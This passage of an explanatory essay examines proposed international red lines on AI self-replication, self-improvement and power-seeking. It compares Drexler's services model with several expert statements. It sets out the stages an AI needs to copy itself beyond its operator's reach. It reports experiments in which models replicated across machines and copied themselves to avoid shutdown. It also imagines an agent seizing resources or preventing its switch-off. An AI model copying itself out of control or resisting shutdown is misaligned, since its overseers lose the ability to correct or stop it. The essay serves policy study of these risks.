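# International red lines on AI self-replication and power-seeking, and how far they restrict AI agents

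## AI services, AI agents and red lines

International red lines on artificial intelligence are prohibitions that governments would agree on and uphold in all circumstances. Scientists and civil-society groups have pressed for them since 2024. They want governments to forbid, among other things, self-replication, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself without human approval, and power-seeking, in which an AI system acts to gain resources, access or influence beyond what its task and permissions allow. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched in September 2025, asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award in computing.

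Self-replication and power-seeking are mainly a worry with AI systems that act on their own over many steps. A system that translates a page and then stops has little opportunity for either. Some people therefore favour a more drastic approach: using powerful AI only for bounded jobs and building no general-purpose autonomous systems. To judge how far the red lines would go towards that, we first need to distinguish AI services from AI agents.

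### One drug, two systems

An AI service is a system that performs a bounded task with bounded resources and returns a result to the people who asked for it. For example, a pharmaceutical company's medical staff might give an AI system the laboratory results for a promising compound and ask for a trial plan. The system works for an hour on a fixed allowance of computing time and returns a plan that sets out the number of patients, the doses, what to measure and when to stop the trial for safety. Its task is then finished. The staff debate the plan, then either revise it and send it to an ethics committee or reject it.

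Suppose the company instead gives a system with the same medical knowledge an email account, a budget and permission to rent computers, and tells it to bring the drug to market. The trial plan is an early step among thousands, and the system chooses the rest. It negotiates with hospitals, answers the regulator's questions and decides what to do when the second trial has disappointing results. This system is an AI agent, meaning that it pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking its own actions. Because the job combines medicine, law, finance and negotiation, a system that could do it would be close to a general agent, which can pursue open-ended goals across most domains.

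An AI agent need not be more intelligent than an AI service, but it chooses its own next steps. An agent trying to bring a drug to market would also benefit from more money, more computers, a second copy of itself to handle the European filing while the first handles the American one, and a way to stop anyone switching it off before approval. None of these would help a service finish a trial plan within the hour. Red lines on self-replication and power-seeking would forbid the agent from taking these shortcuts but still let the company use it, whereas a ban on general agents would not.

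The border between services and agents is not sharp, though. The company could do much of the work with services alone, using one for the plan, one for the hospital contracts and one for the regulator's dossier, with a person reading and signing off each output before the next step. If the staff tire of reading and write a script that passes each output straight to the next system, they have built something very like the agent from parts that each looked harmless.

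### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

The idea of getting everything from AI services comes mainly from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler objected to picturing very advanced AI as a single mind-like agent that has goals, improves itself and grows powerful. He thought this picture came from idealised models of human decision makers. Developers at the time were actually producing translation, image recognition and search. He called these services, meaning tasks that a system performs for a client, whether a person or another program.

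Drexler argued that narrow AI services could together amount to general intelligence. He described general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities, and developing a new ability as a job that can be split into tasks, such as finding out what the client needs, then designing, building, testing, monitoring and upgrading a product. AI systems could do each task as a service, and together they would provide the service of developing new services. The general ability then lies in what he called "a pool of functionality", and no single system has to contain it. Nor does any system have to modify itself, since the systems that build products stay separate from the products. AI research can also speed itself up in this way. Drexler expected the process to reach abilities far beyond human ones, possibly fast.

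Drexler's safety argument depends on services delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a wide range of goals give an AI reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Drexler accepted this only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, however much intelligence it applies. For a task like that, acquiring extra resources is waste, which developers who optimise for cost and speed will tend to eliminate. Broad knowledge does no harm here, and knowing geophysics may make a system a better translator.

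The strength of the argument depends on the bounds. Drexler himself wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents. He also wanted more study of how services might produce agent-like behaviour by interacting, which is roughly what happened with the script above.

Drexler used medicine as one of his test cases. The AI-safety researcher Nate Soares had imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer, and had pointed out that nothing in the instruction rules out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Drexler replied that biomedical research consists of many tasks, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, allocating funds and managing projects, and that different AI systems could take over each of them. Funding, experiments on living subjects and clinical use call for strong human oversight, usually by law, and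 he counted that oversight as part of the job. He argued more generally that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose among. Leaving the choice to people has little downside in long-term strategy, but it may be a serious disadvantage in missile defence or high-speed trading, where he expected competition to push people into handing over control.

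In Drexler's model, agents are one class of product that services can build, and he did not object to stable agents that keep to a task. He argued that general, self-modifying agents offer "no compelling value" over services, a claim other researchers dispute. He also thought people would probably build such agents anyway "unless actively prevented", because services good enough to build everything else would make them easier to build.

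In a services-only world, people get the benefits of very capable AI from services and neither build nor run general agents. This is what remains of Drexler's model if somebody stops people from building such agents. It is stricter than anything Drexler described, because his report was partly a forecast and partly advice to developers, and both left general agents possible. But it still allows software that acts in the world over many steps within one job, such as the software that steers a car.

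### What makes a prohibition a red line

A red line is a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that is meant to hold under all circumstances. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* use the term for things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts how to set limits for advanced AI. For the survey, they treated a red line as a kind of threshold based on model capabilities that are unacceptable "regardless of mitigations", but noted that no definition is universally accepted.

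An ordinary threshold is a measured level of capability or risk at which a stated duty begins. Unlike a red line, it lets the activity go ahead once that duty is met. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of an expert meeting on the OECD's AI policy website, gives an example from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. If a design misses that figure, the aircraft may fly once engineers have corrected the design. Similarly, an AI model that reaches a certain skill at cyberattack, for example, needs stronger safeguards, and the developer may release it once they are in place. At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", an exception that a red line does not allow.

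Company safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, consist largely of thresholds. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* see red lines beginning to operate in these policies and cite OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of cyber-offence ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The commitment is strict, but OpenAI itself decides when the safeguards are adequate, and the commitment applies to no other company.

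Guidelines are weak in a different way, because they are not binding. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all 193 member states adopted, calls for a prohibition on social scoring and mass surveillance. That prohibition is a red line in content, but a state that ignores it breaks no treaty.

### Uses and behaviours

Some red lines limit how people use AI, and others limit how the AI itself behaves. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a Forum council, illustrates the difference with surveillance. The European Union's AI Act restricts how people may use AI to analyse video, which is a red line on use. A red line on behaviour would forbid an AI agent to spy through webcams, even when spying would help it carry out a legitimate request.

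In the drug company example, a red line on use would cover an executive who has the system forge patient consent forms. The executive chose to do it, and the law can punish them afterwards. A red line on behaviour would cover an agent that copies itself onto a hospital's servers to speed up the filing. Nobody asked the agent to do that, and the executive may learn of it from the hospital.

Use lines and behaviour lines therefore need to be enforced differently. Russell's World Economic Forum group expects use lines to work mostly through penalties after a violation, and behaviour lines to need design requirements in advance as well. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 post on the OECD's AI policy website, goes further on behaviour lines. It argues that developers should have to demonstrate beforehand that their system will stay within the line,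 because no fine can deter an irreversible loss of human control. This requirement would apply to the red lines on self-replication and power-seeking, since both are behaviour lines.

### Capability and propensity

A system's capability is what it is able to do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when nothing stops it. A tester measures the drug agent's capability for self-replication by telling it to copy itself to a spare server and checking whether the copy runs. To measure its propensity, the tester gives it ordinary work and access to a spare server, without mentioning copying, and counts how often it copies itself.

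The second measurement is much harder to trust. Although one success shows that an agent can copy itself, a hundred runs without copying show only that it did not do so in those hundred situations. It will face others, some of them set up by people trying to make it misbehave. The OECD website's post on global red lines gives this as the reason that statistical error rates are not enough for a behavioural line and that developers need robust behaviour for essentially all inputs, including hostile ones.

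Drafters of red lines do not always distinguish what a system can do from what it does. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* explains behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", and its sample line on self-replication would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of" replicating without authorisation. Under the World Economic Forum version, AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves, which restricts conduct rather than capability. Under the first wording, a developer breaks the rule by building an agent that could copy itself, even if it never has and perhaps never would. The second permits the same agent until it copies itself, so safety depends on an estimate of its propensity to do so. One of the 98 statements that Schuett and colleagues put to their experts was that capability thresholds should rely more on propensities as systems become more capable.

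A services-only world would rely heavily on denying AI systems the opportunity to copy themselves. The system that drafts the trial plan might be capable of copying itself, and its propensity to do so might be unknown, but it has only an hour, a fixed amount of computing power and no access to a server.

### The five parts of a red line

A sentence that forbids something does not yet do anything. A red line that is to work needs five parts.

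| Part | What it settles | Example: the drug agent copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Which act the line forbids | Does a backup count as a copy? Whose approval makes copying lawful? |
| Test | How an examiner decides whether a system crosses the line | A trial with a spare server and the means to copy |
| Detection | How anyone finds out about a crossing in the world | Server logs, inspections, staff who report it |
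| Parties bound | Who owes the duty | The drug company, the developer that sold the agent, the states where they sit |
| Consequence | What follows a breach, and who can impose it | Shutdown, a fine, loss of a licence |

Proposals so far have focused mainly on how to word the red lines. Russell's World Economic Forum group wants a red line to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, and concedes that several of its own nine examples don't meet these criteria. For instance, whether advice on weapons of mass destruction is effective depends on what the person asking already knows. The post on the OECD website suggests defining which conduct is definitely acceptable and which is definitely not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. It treats self-replication as easier to define than power-seeking.

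The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* groups testing and detection together as verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. But testing and detection fail in different ways. A developer can submit a model that passes every test while running another that no examiner has seen. Even testing may not be feasible. A post on the OECD website considers whether developers of today's large language models could prove that their systems will stay within a given line, and concludes that "probably they cannot". The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) would use evidence from monitoring real incidents to refine and enforce the lines.

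There is least agreement on the consequences of a breach. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues mostly thought that a company should disclose a breach publicly and inform the main stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else it should do. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would combine a treaty, national regulators with licences and severe penalties, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from IDAIS, a series of meetings between AI scientists, would make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules.

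Even if governments managed all of this for self-replication and power-seeking, the drug company could still build its agent and tell it to bring the drug to market, as long as the agent made no unauthorised copies of itself and took nothing beyond its permissions. In a services-only world, the company could not do this. How close would the red lines bring us to a services-only world, and what would states have to add to get there?

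## What the statements since 2024 ask for

The red lines now under discussion come mostly from scientists and civil-society groups, who have published about ten joint statements since March 2024. The statements differ considerably in what they would forbid. In Beijing in 2024, a group of scientists named both self-replication and power-seeking as red lines for all AI systems. Two and a half years later, a coalition of civil-society groups asked governments above all to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Their statement does not mention power-seeking.

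### Five lines from Beijing

Later campaigners keep citing a list of red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western experts draft joint statements. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the series in October 2023 with a meeting near Oxford. The participants recommended that governments define red lines and terminate any system that crossed one, including all its copies, but they did not say what the lines should be.

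At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they wrote down five. In the statement that IDAIS published:

- No AI system should be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This also covers a system that builds new AI systems of similar or greater ability.
- No AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- No AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
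- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The fifth line protects the rest, since testers learn nothing from a system that can reliably hide what it can do.

The scientists wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, so that each government would know which powerful systems exist on its territory and could stop dangerous ones from spreading. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross a line, for example through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Beyond the red lines, the scientists also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a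 third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Twenty-four people signed the statement, according to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, IDAIS's history of the series. They included the Turing Award winners Hinton, Bengio and Yao, the Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic signed.

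On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account published by FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran the series. This is the hosts' own description, and expressing enthusiasm does not commit a government to the red lines.

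### Proving that a system stays within the lines

The Beijing group had promised to build on its list at later meetings, but when IDAIS met again, in Venice in September 2024, the participants worked on enforcement instead. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), also by the organisers, describes the meeting's purpose as finding ways to prevent breaches of the Beijing lines.

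IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) adds no new red lines. It would require developers of the most advanced AI to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined" in Beijing. How much a developer had to demonstrate would depend on early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a line. For self-replication, a model might reach such a threshold when it can rent a server and transfer its own files there but cannot get the copy running.

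Below the thresholds, limited testing would be enough. Above them, the developer would submit a safety case, which the signatories described as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. They considered testing alone too weak because it gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Governments could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. After release, developers would keep monitoring the model, and automatic checks would shut it down if someone ran it outside the setting it was designed for.

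They also asked for money and research to develop verification, so that a state could eventually check another's claims about its AI systems. The published versions of the statement differ on the amount. Nathan Gardels, editor of the magazine *Noema*, reproduced a version in which the research funds should grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. In the other, they asked only for "a significant fraction".

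Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 and eventually helped prepare several arms-control treaties, including a test-ban treaty. The comparison is useful for the method but overstates the results so far, since the Venice signatories were still asking for "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines". The news site Futurism found their statement strong on what to do but relatively vague on what the risks are, which is fair because the statement left the content of the red lines to the Beijing text.

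With the Venice statement, the group moved closer to the companies and governments that would have to carry out its proposals. The signatories included Zhipu AI's chief scientist, a senior official from Singapore's digital regulator, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the first employee of a leading American AI company to sign one of these red-line statements.

Singapore's government then tried a less contentious kind of agreement. In 2025 it brought together representatives of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and, according to Euronews (2025), leaders from 11 countries, including the US and China. The resulting Singapore Consensus is a research agenda for assessing AI systems, making them trustworthy and controlling them. Unlike the Beijing list, it forbids nothing. The aim, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*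 (2025), was to find research areas that people broadly agree are valuable, which explains how rival companies and states could all take part.

A second exchange followed in May 2026 and again produced a research agenda, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Its stated purpose is to get governments and companies to invest enough for safety research to keep pace with AI capabilities. It lists people from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI Safety Institute, so the exchange has remained international.

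IDAIS returned to red lines in Shanghai in July 2025. The participants called on developers to provide safety assurance, on the international community to set "global verifiable red lines" with an international body to coordinate standards and verification, and on researchers to find ways to build AI that is safe by design. The organisers' summary describes the lines as actions AI must never take, but doesn't list any. The participants focused on deception, the fifth of the Beijing lines, because they believed the evidence had changed. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on AI safety in China, notes that earlier IDAIS statements had mostly described future dangers, while this one warned that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the statement, so the newsletter isn't an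 independent source, but the quotation supports its reading.

Bowman signed again in Shanghai, alongside a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research institute. The signatories still came from both sides of the AI race, but the text was less specific than the Beijing statement, which had named acts. The Shanghai text mainly asked for a procedure by which governments would name and check such acts.

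### The Global Call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* brought this approach to a much larger public. The Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it on 22 September 2025 at a high-level UN meeting in New York. According to its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by then, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

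By the middle of 2026, the list of signatories to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Employees of the leading American companies had signed as individuals, but their employers had not. These employees included OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind, and Jason Clinton, who is responsible for information security at Anthropic. The call's website lists several Chinese organisations as signatories, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. Z.ai is the clearest case of a large AI developer supporting the call as a company.

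The signatories call for red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but the core text doesn't specify which acts the red lines should forbid. The organisers say on their website that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line, and they give examples instead.

Six of the examples restrict how people use AI, covering nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonation of humans, children's safety and mass persuasion. The other four concern the behaviour of AI systems. Three of these have counterparts on the Beijing list: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and self-replication or significant self-improvement without human authorisation. The fourth would prohibit AI systems that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control of them. The examples do not include the other two Beijing lines, power-seeking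 and deception.

One of the organisers' three main arguments for red lines is that even rival states can agree on them, because all want to avoid a disaster that would cross their borders. The organisers call red lines the "lowest common denominator" for this reason. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, head of the French Center for AI Safety, told reporters that nations that can't yet agree on what they want to do with AI should at least agree on what it must never do, according to The Verge Today.

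To show that agreement is possible, the organisers point out that the US and China both accept human control of nuclear weapons and that UNESCO's members adopted a text against social scoring. In both cases, states accepted limits on what people do with AI. The argument is weaker for the lines on how AI itself behaves, which matter most to AI agents, because there the organisers mainly cite experts rather than states. They cite a consensus of Chinese and American scientists on self-replication, and guidelines from experts and civil-society groups on termination.

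Their second argument is urgency, because they expect waiting to leave less room for effective intervention, both technically and politically. They cite a 2024 Google DeepMind safety evaluation in which experts thought AI systems might become able to replicate and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. If that was roughly right, a treaty negotiation of normal length would finish after AI systems had gained this ability. That supports starting early, though it doesn't show that states could agree on something useful by the end of 2026.

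Finally, the organisers cite earlier treaties as precedents. States negotiated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. The body set up under the Chemical Weapons Convention has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The organisers also mention the 1997 ban on landmines and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which coalitions of smaller states agreed without the largest military powers.

 

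These precedents are weaker than the organisers suggest. A landmine ban without the US and China still protects people in the countries that join, but a ban on self-replicating AI without those two would leave most of the danger in place, because most of the leading developers are based there. Copies of an AI model are also harder for inspectors to count and destroy than stockpiles of chemical weapons, because they are files.

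### A call without lines

A government could endorse the Global Call without giving anything up, because the text doesn't specify what governments would have to forbid. Some supporters also had reservations about the wording. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed because he thought people had done too little about the risks, although he couldn't fully endorse the word "soon" and had a different view of what current models are doing. The text had to be loose to suit both him and OpenAI's chief scientist. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* welcomed the call as a meaningful step, but warned that the signatories would find it hard to turn words into action.

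The organisers reply that a campaign should not define the lines, and that the definitions must come from dialogue between scientists and diplomats. They add that any eventual treaty would need a clear list of prohibitions. This division of labour is reasonable, since each line they specified would have lost them signatures.

But their timetable was more modest than their demand. They hoped that by the end of 2026 either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would start negotiating a treaty. Either outcome would have left governments at the start of a negotiation, without the operational and enforced limits that the call demands. In September 2026, The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that no such agreement existed.

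The organisers tried to define the red lines in six workshops, held in five countries in the first six months. They report that the same six areas of risk came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. They regard this as a sign of convergence, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same campaign convened the workshops, and it is much easier to agree that loss of control is a danger than to agree on which act to forbid.

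One of the six was the Athens Roundtable, which met in London and drew 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society published its report in February 2026. The report lists possible red lines for seven areas of risk, including AI control of critical infrastructure. It describes them as ideas that gathered notable support in group discussions but "do not represent full consensus among participants." The specific wording was therefore still unsettled five months after the Global Call, even among people who had met to discuss red lines.

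In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

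This prohibition depends on how capable a system is, not on whether it acts by itself. It would allow the drug company's agent as long as the agent was no better than a good human team. It might well prohibit the outcome Drexler hoped for, a set of services that together far surpass human ability.

### From power-seeking to self-improvement

In 2026 the scientists of IDAIS, meeting in London, turned to people who misuse AI. They warned that within a year groups with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states, and that biological misuse would soon follow, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The article lists loss of control over autonomous AI systems among the broader challenges ahead. The four founders of IDAIS, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang, all signed the declaration.

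Others became more concerned with the speed of AI development. In July 2026 a group of employees published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) put recursive self-improvement, or RSI, first. AI Safety Connect, which runs events on AI governance, wrote it with the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, the two lead organisers of the Global Call.

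By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed. Most of the organisations are civil-society and research groups, including the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, and none is a large AI developer or Chinese university. The coalition is much smaller and more Western than the one behind the Global Call, though the list was only four days old.

The signatories want governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". They argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap, leaving less time to deal with every other risk. Companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits on self-improvement. The signatories object to this and want governments to use those limits to establish a common threshold that an independent party verifies.

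Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the signatories, gave a more technical reason at AI Safety Connect's conference that week. She said that as AI takes over more of the development process, it becomes extremely difficult to ensure that new systems have the objectives people want, according to El Cronista's news report *UN*. Zheng Nanning, an academic who had briefed China's Politburo on AI, had already raised a similar worry at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, when he warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control.

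The signatories added three supporting demands. They want an independent authority that can enforce rules on developers, including rules for AI systems used only inside companies, where self-improvement would start. They also want auditors who choose what to test and may publish what they find, and mechanisms for handling crises, including ways to shut AI systems down. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute made a similar appeal on the same day, in response to a call by heads of government for human control of AI. His *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

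The table compares six of the statements. It leaves out the Singapore Consensus, which sets research priorities, and the Athens report, which records a discussion.

| Statement | Self-replication | Self-improvement | Power-seeking | Shutdown | Verification | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Forbidden without human approval | Forbidden without human approval | Forbidden | Not named | International audit of national rules | Loss of market access |
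| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | Through the Beijing lines | Through the Beijing lines | Through the Beijing lines | For models running outside their intended setting | Independent audits and new research | Loss of market access, among others |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 (organisers' summary) | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | International coordinating body | Not named |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Example of a line | Example of a line | Not named | Example of a line | International technical body | Severe penalties under national law |
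| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| AI Safety Connect, September 2026 | Not named | Limited until safe | Not named | Demanded as part of crisis response | Independently verified threshold | Liability and an enforcing authority |

The demands made after Venice no longer include power-seeking, and the organisers of the later statements give no reason. One likely explanation is that they wanted "clear and verifiable" lines, and the Beijing wording depends on the word "unduly", which is open to dispute in almost every case. The September 2026 signatories described their list as the most urgent priorities, not a complete list, so they haven't rejected the older line. But a diplomat working only from the recent statements would have no text on power-seeking to start from.

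The first Beijing red line covered both self-replication and self-improvement, and the Global Call put them in the same example. By September 2026, self-improvement had become a separate demand. Under the Beijing wording, a company may let its AI systems build their successors as long as people approve and assist. AI Safety Connect's signatories are stricter and would limit this even where the company approves, because they don't trust companies to judge their own safety. But they are also more flexible, because they would lift the limit once self-improvement can be done safely. That makes it a threshold rather than a red line in the strict sense.

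## The red line on self-replication and self-improvement

The IDAIS Beijing red line and the example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* sound alike but differ in most of their important words.

| | Beijing, March 2024 | Global Call's example |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what the line covers | Any AI system "able to" do it | Developing and deploying systems "capable of" it |
| Copying | Exact copies, and new systems "of similar or greater abilities" | "Replicating", with no definition |
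| Improving | Any improvement | Only "significantly" improving |
| What makes it lawful | "Explicit human approval and assistance" | "Explicit human authorization" |

### Whose approval, and for what

Both versions forbid an ability but make an exception for human approval, which doesn't change what a system is able to do. If the drug company's agent has the skill to copy itself and access to a server, it can do so with or without approval. The exception makes sense only if the system lacks something it needs, such as a password, until a person supplies it. The Beijing scientists may have had this in mind, since they required assistance as well as approval. The Global Call's example drops "assistance", so a person only has to give permission, and an agent can ignore the lack of it.

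Neither version is easy to apply to everyday commercial uses of AI. Suppose the service that drafts trial plans is busiest on Monday mornings, so ordinary cloud software starts twenty more copies of the model and deletes them at noon, following a rule that an engineer set months ago. Nobody approves the individual copies or helps to make them. If the "AI system" is the model alone, it has not copied itself, because the cloud software did the copying. If the system includes the software around the model, it has copied itself twenty times, and it stays within the line only if the engineer's blanket approval counts as explicit. Banning this kind of automatic copying would stop a great deal of commercial AI.

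The drug agent raises the same problem more sharply, because here the agent itself decides to make the copies. It starts five more instances of its own model, one for each hospital contract it has to read. The company approved an agent with this feature, but nobody approved these five instances. They are as capable as the original, yet they hardly make the agent harder to control, because they all run on the developer's servers and the developer can stop them.

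Suppose the developer uses its current model to write code and choose training data for the next one. The second sentence of the Beijing line covers this, since the model is helping to create a more capable system. Under the Global Call's wording, a lawyer could argue that the model has not improved "itself", because the successor is a different model. The argument hardly matters in practice, because the developer wants the successor and so has approved the work under either version.

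The texts also don't specify which human has to approve. If any human's approval is enough, the red line doesn't cover a criminal who downloads a model and orders it to spread across other people's computers, because the criminal has explicitly approved the copying and probably helped with it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper by the Berkeley research group Palisade Research, treats this as one of two dangers. The other is agents that copy themselves on their own initiative, which the red line would still cover.

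### Why scientists singled out copying

An operator can normally switch off an AI system that behaves dangerously, but this works only if the operator can reach every running copy. A copy on a computer that the operator doesn't know about keeps running after the original stops, and it can make more copies. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, fears that nobody could shut down a rogue AI that had copied itself to thousands of computers around the world. Earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that need safeguards.

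The danger therefore comes from copies escaping their operator's control, which neither red line mentions. Twenty extra copies are harmless if the company running them can delete them, but one copy on an unknown server is dangerous because the company can't delete it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides self-replication into four stages. A system has to obtain its own weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model), obtain computing power, get a copy running there, and then persist, meaning keep its access to the machine. These stages help in judging experiments, because an experimenter can make the task much easier by completing some of them in advance.

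They also show that whether a system is "able to" copy itself depends on its surroundings as well as its skill. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, so such a model might fail at the first stage even if it is good at every later one. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the first stage is already complete. A company can therefore comply with an ability-based line by guarding its weights, which a developer that publishes its weights cannot do.

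### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai became the first to announce that AI had crossed this line. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai et al., 2024) reports their tests of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in versions with about 70 billion weights. The researchers connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer and read the results, told it to "replicate yourself" on the local device, and left it alone. A trial counted as a success if a second, separate system with the same functions was running at the end.

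The Qwen system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five. Neither refused the instruction in any trial. In three trials the Llama system failed to identify what a copy requires, and once a system shut down its own model while trying to clear an obstacle. OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models and reported the lowest level of risk. The Fudan team followed a similar method but prompted the models to plan in more detail.

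Their title overstates what the experiment showed. The model's files were already in the folder where the system started work, and the machine had enough processors to run two complete systems, so the researchers had completed the first two stages for it. Nobody tried to find or remove the copy, so they didn't test the fourth stage either. In an earlier run the system did copy itself from one machine to another, but both machines belonged to the researchers and were on the same local network. In a further scenario, a system copied itself just before a shutdown because the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown and instructed it to replicate.

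A human also requested every one of these copies, so if the red line bans acts, no system crossed it. The Fudan claim depends on reading the line as a ban on ability, and on accepting that copying files within one well-equipped machine is the ability it bans.

A second study from the same group is harder to dismiss. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems, again with ten trials each. This time each system had to get past a login to a separate virtual machine, move its own files there, install what was missing and start a working copy. Eleven of the 32 managed it at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights, which fits on a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion. No model scoring below 39 on LiveBench, a general test of AI ability, succeeded.

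The ability to self-replicate is hard to prohibit because it is linked to general ability. Moving files, installing software and starting a program are ordinary computer administration, and companies want agents that do them well. The Fudan team found that success at self-replication correlated most closely with skill at reasoning, language and following instructions, none of which a regulator could sensibly ban.

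The researchers also report cases in which a system working on another task discovered that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. These cases are evidence that such copying can happen, but weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers built the scenario to look for it.

### From component tasks to a whole copy

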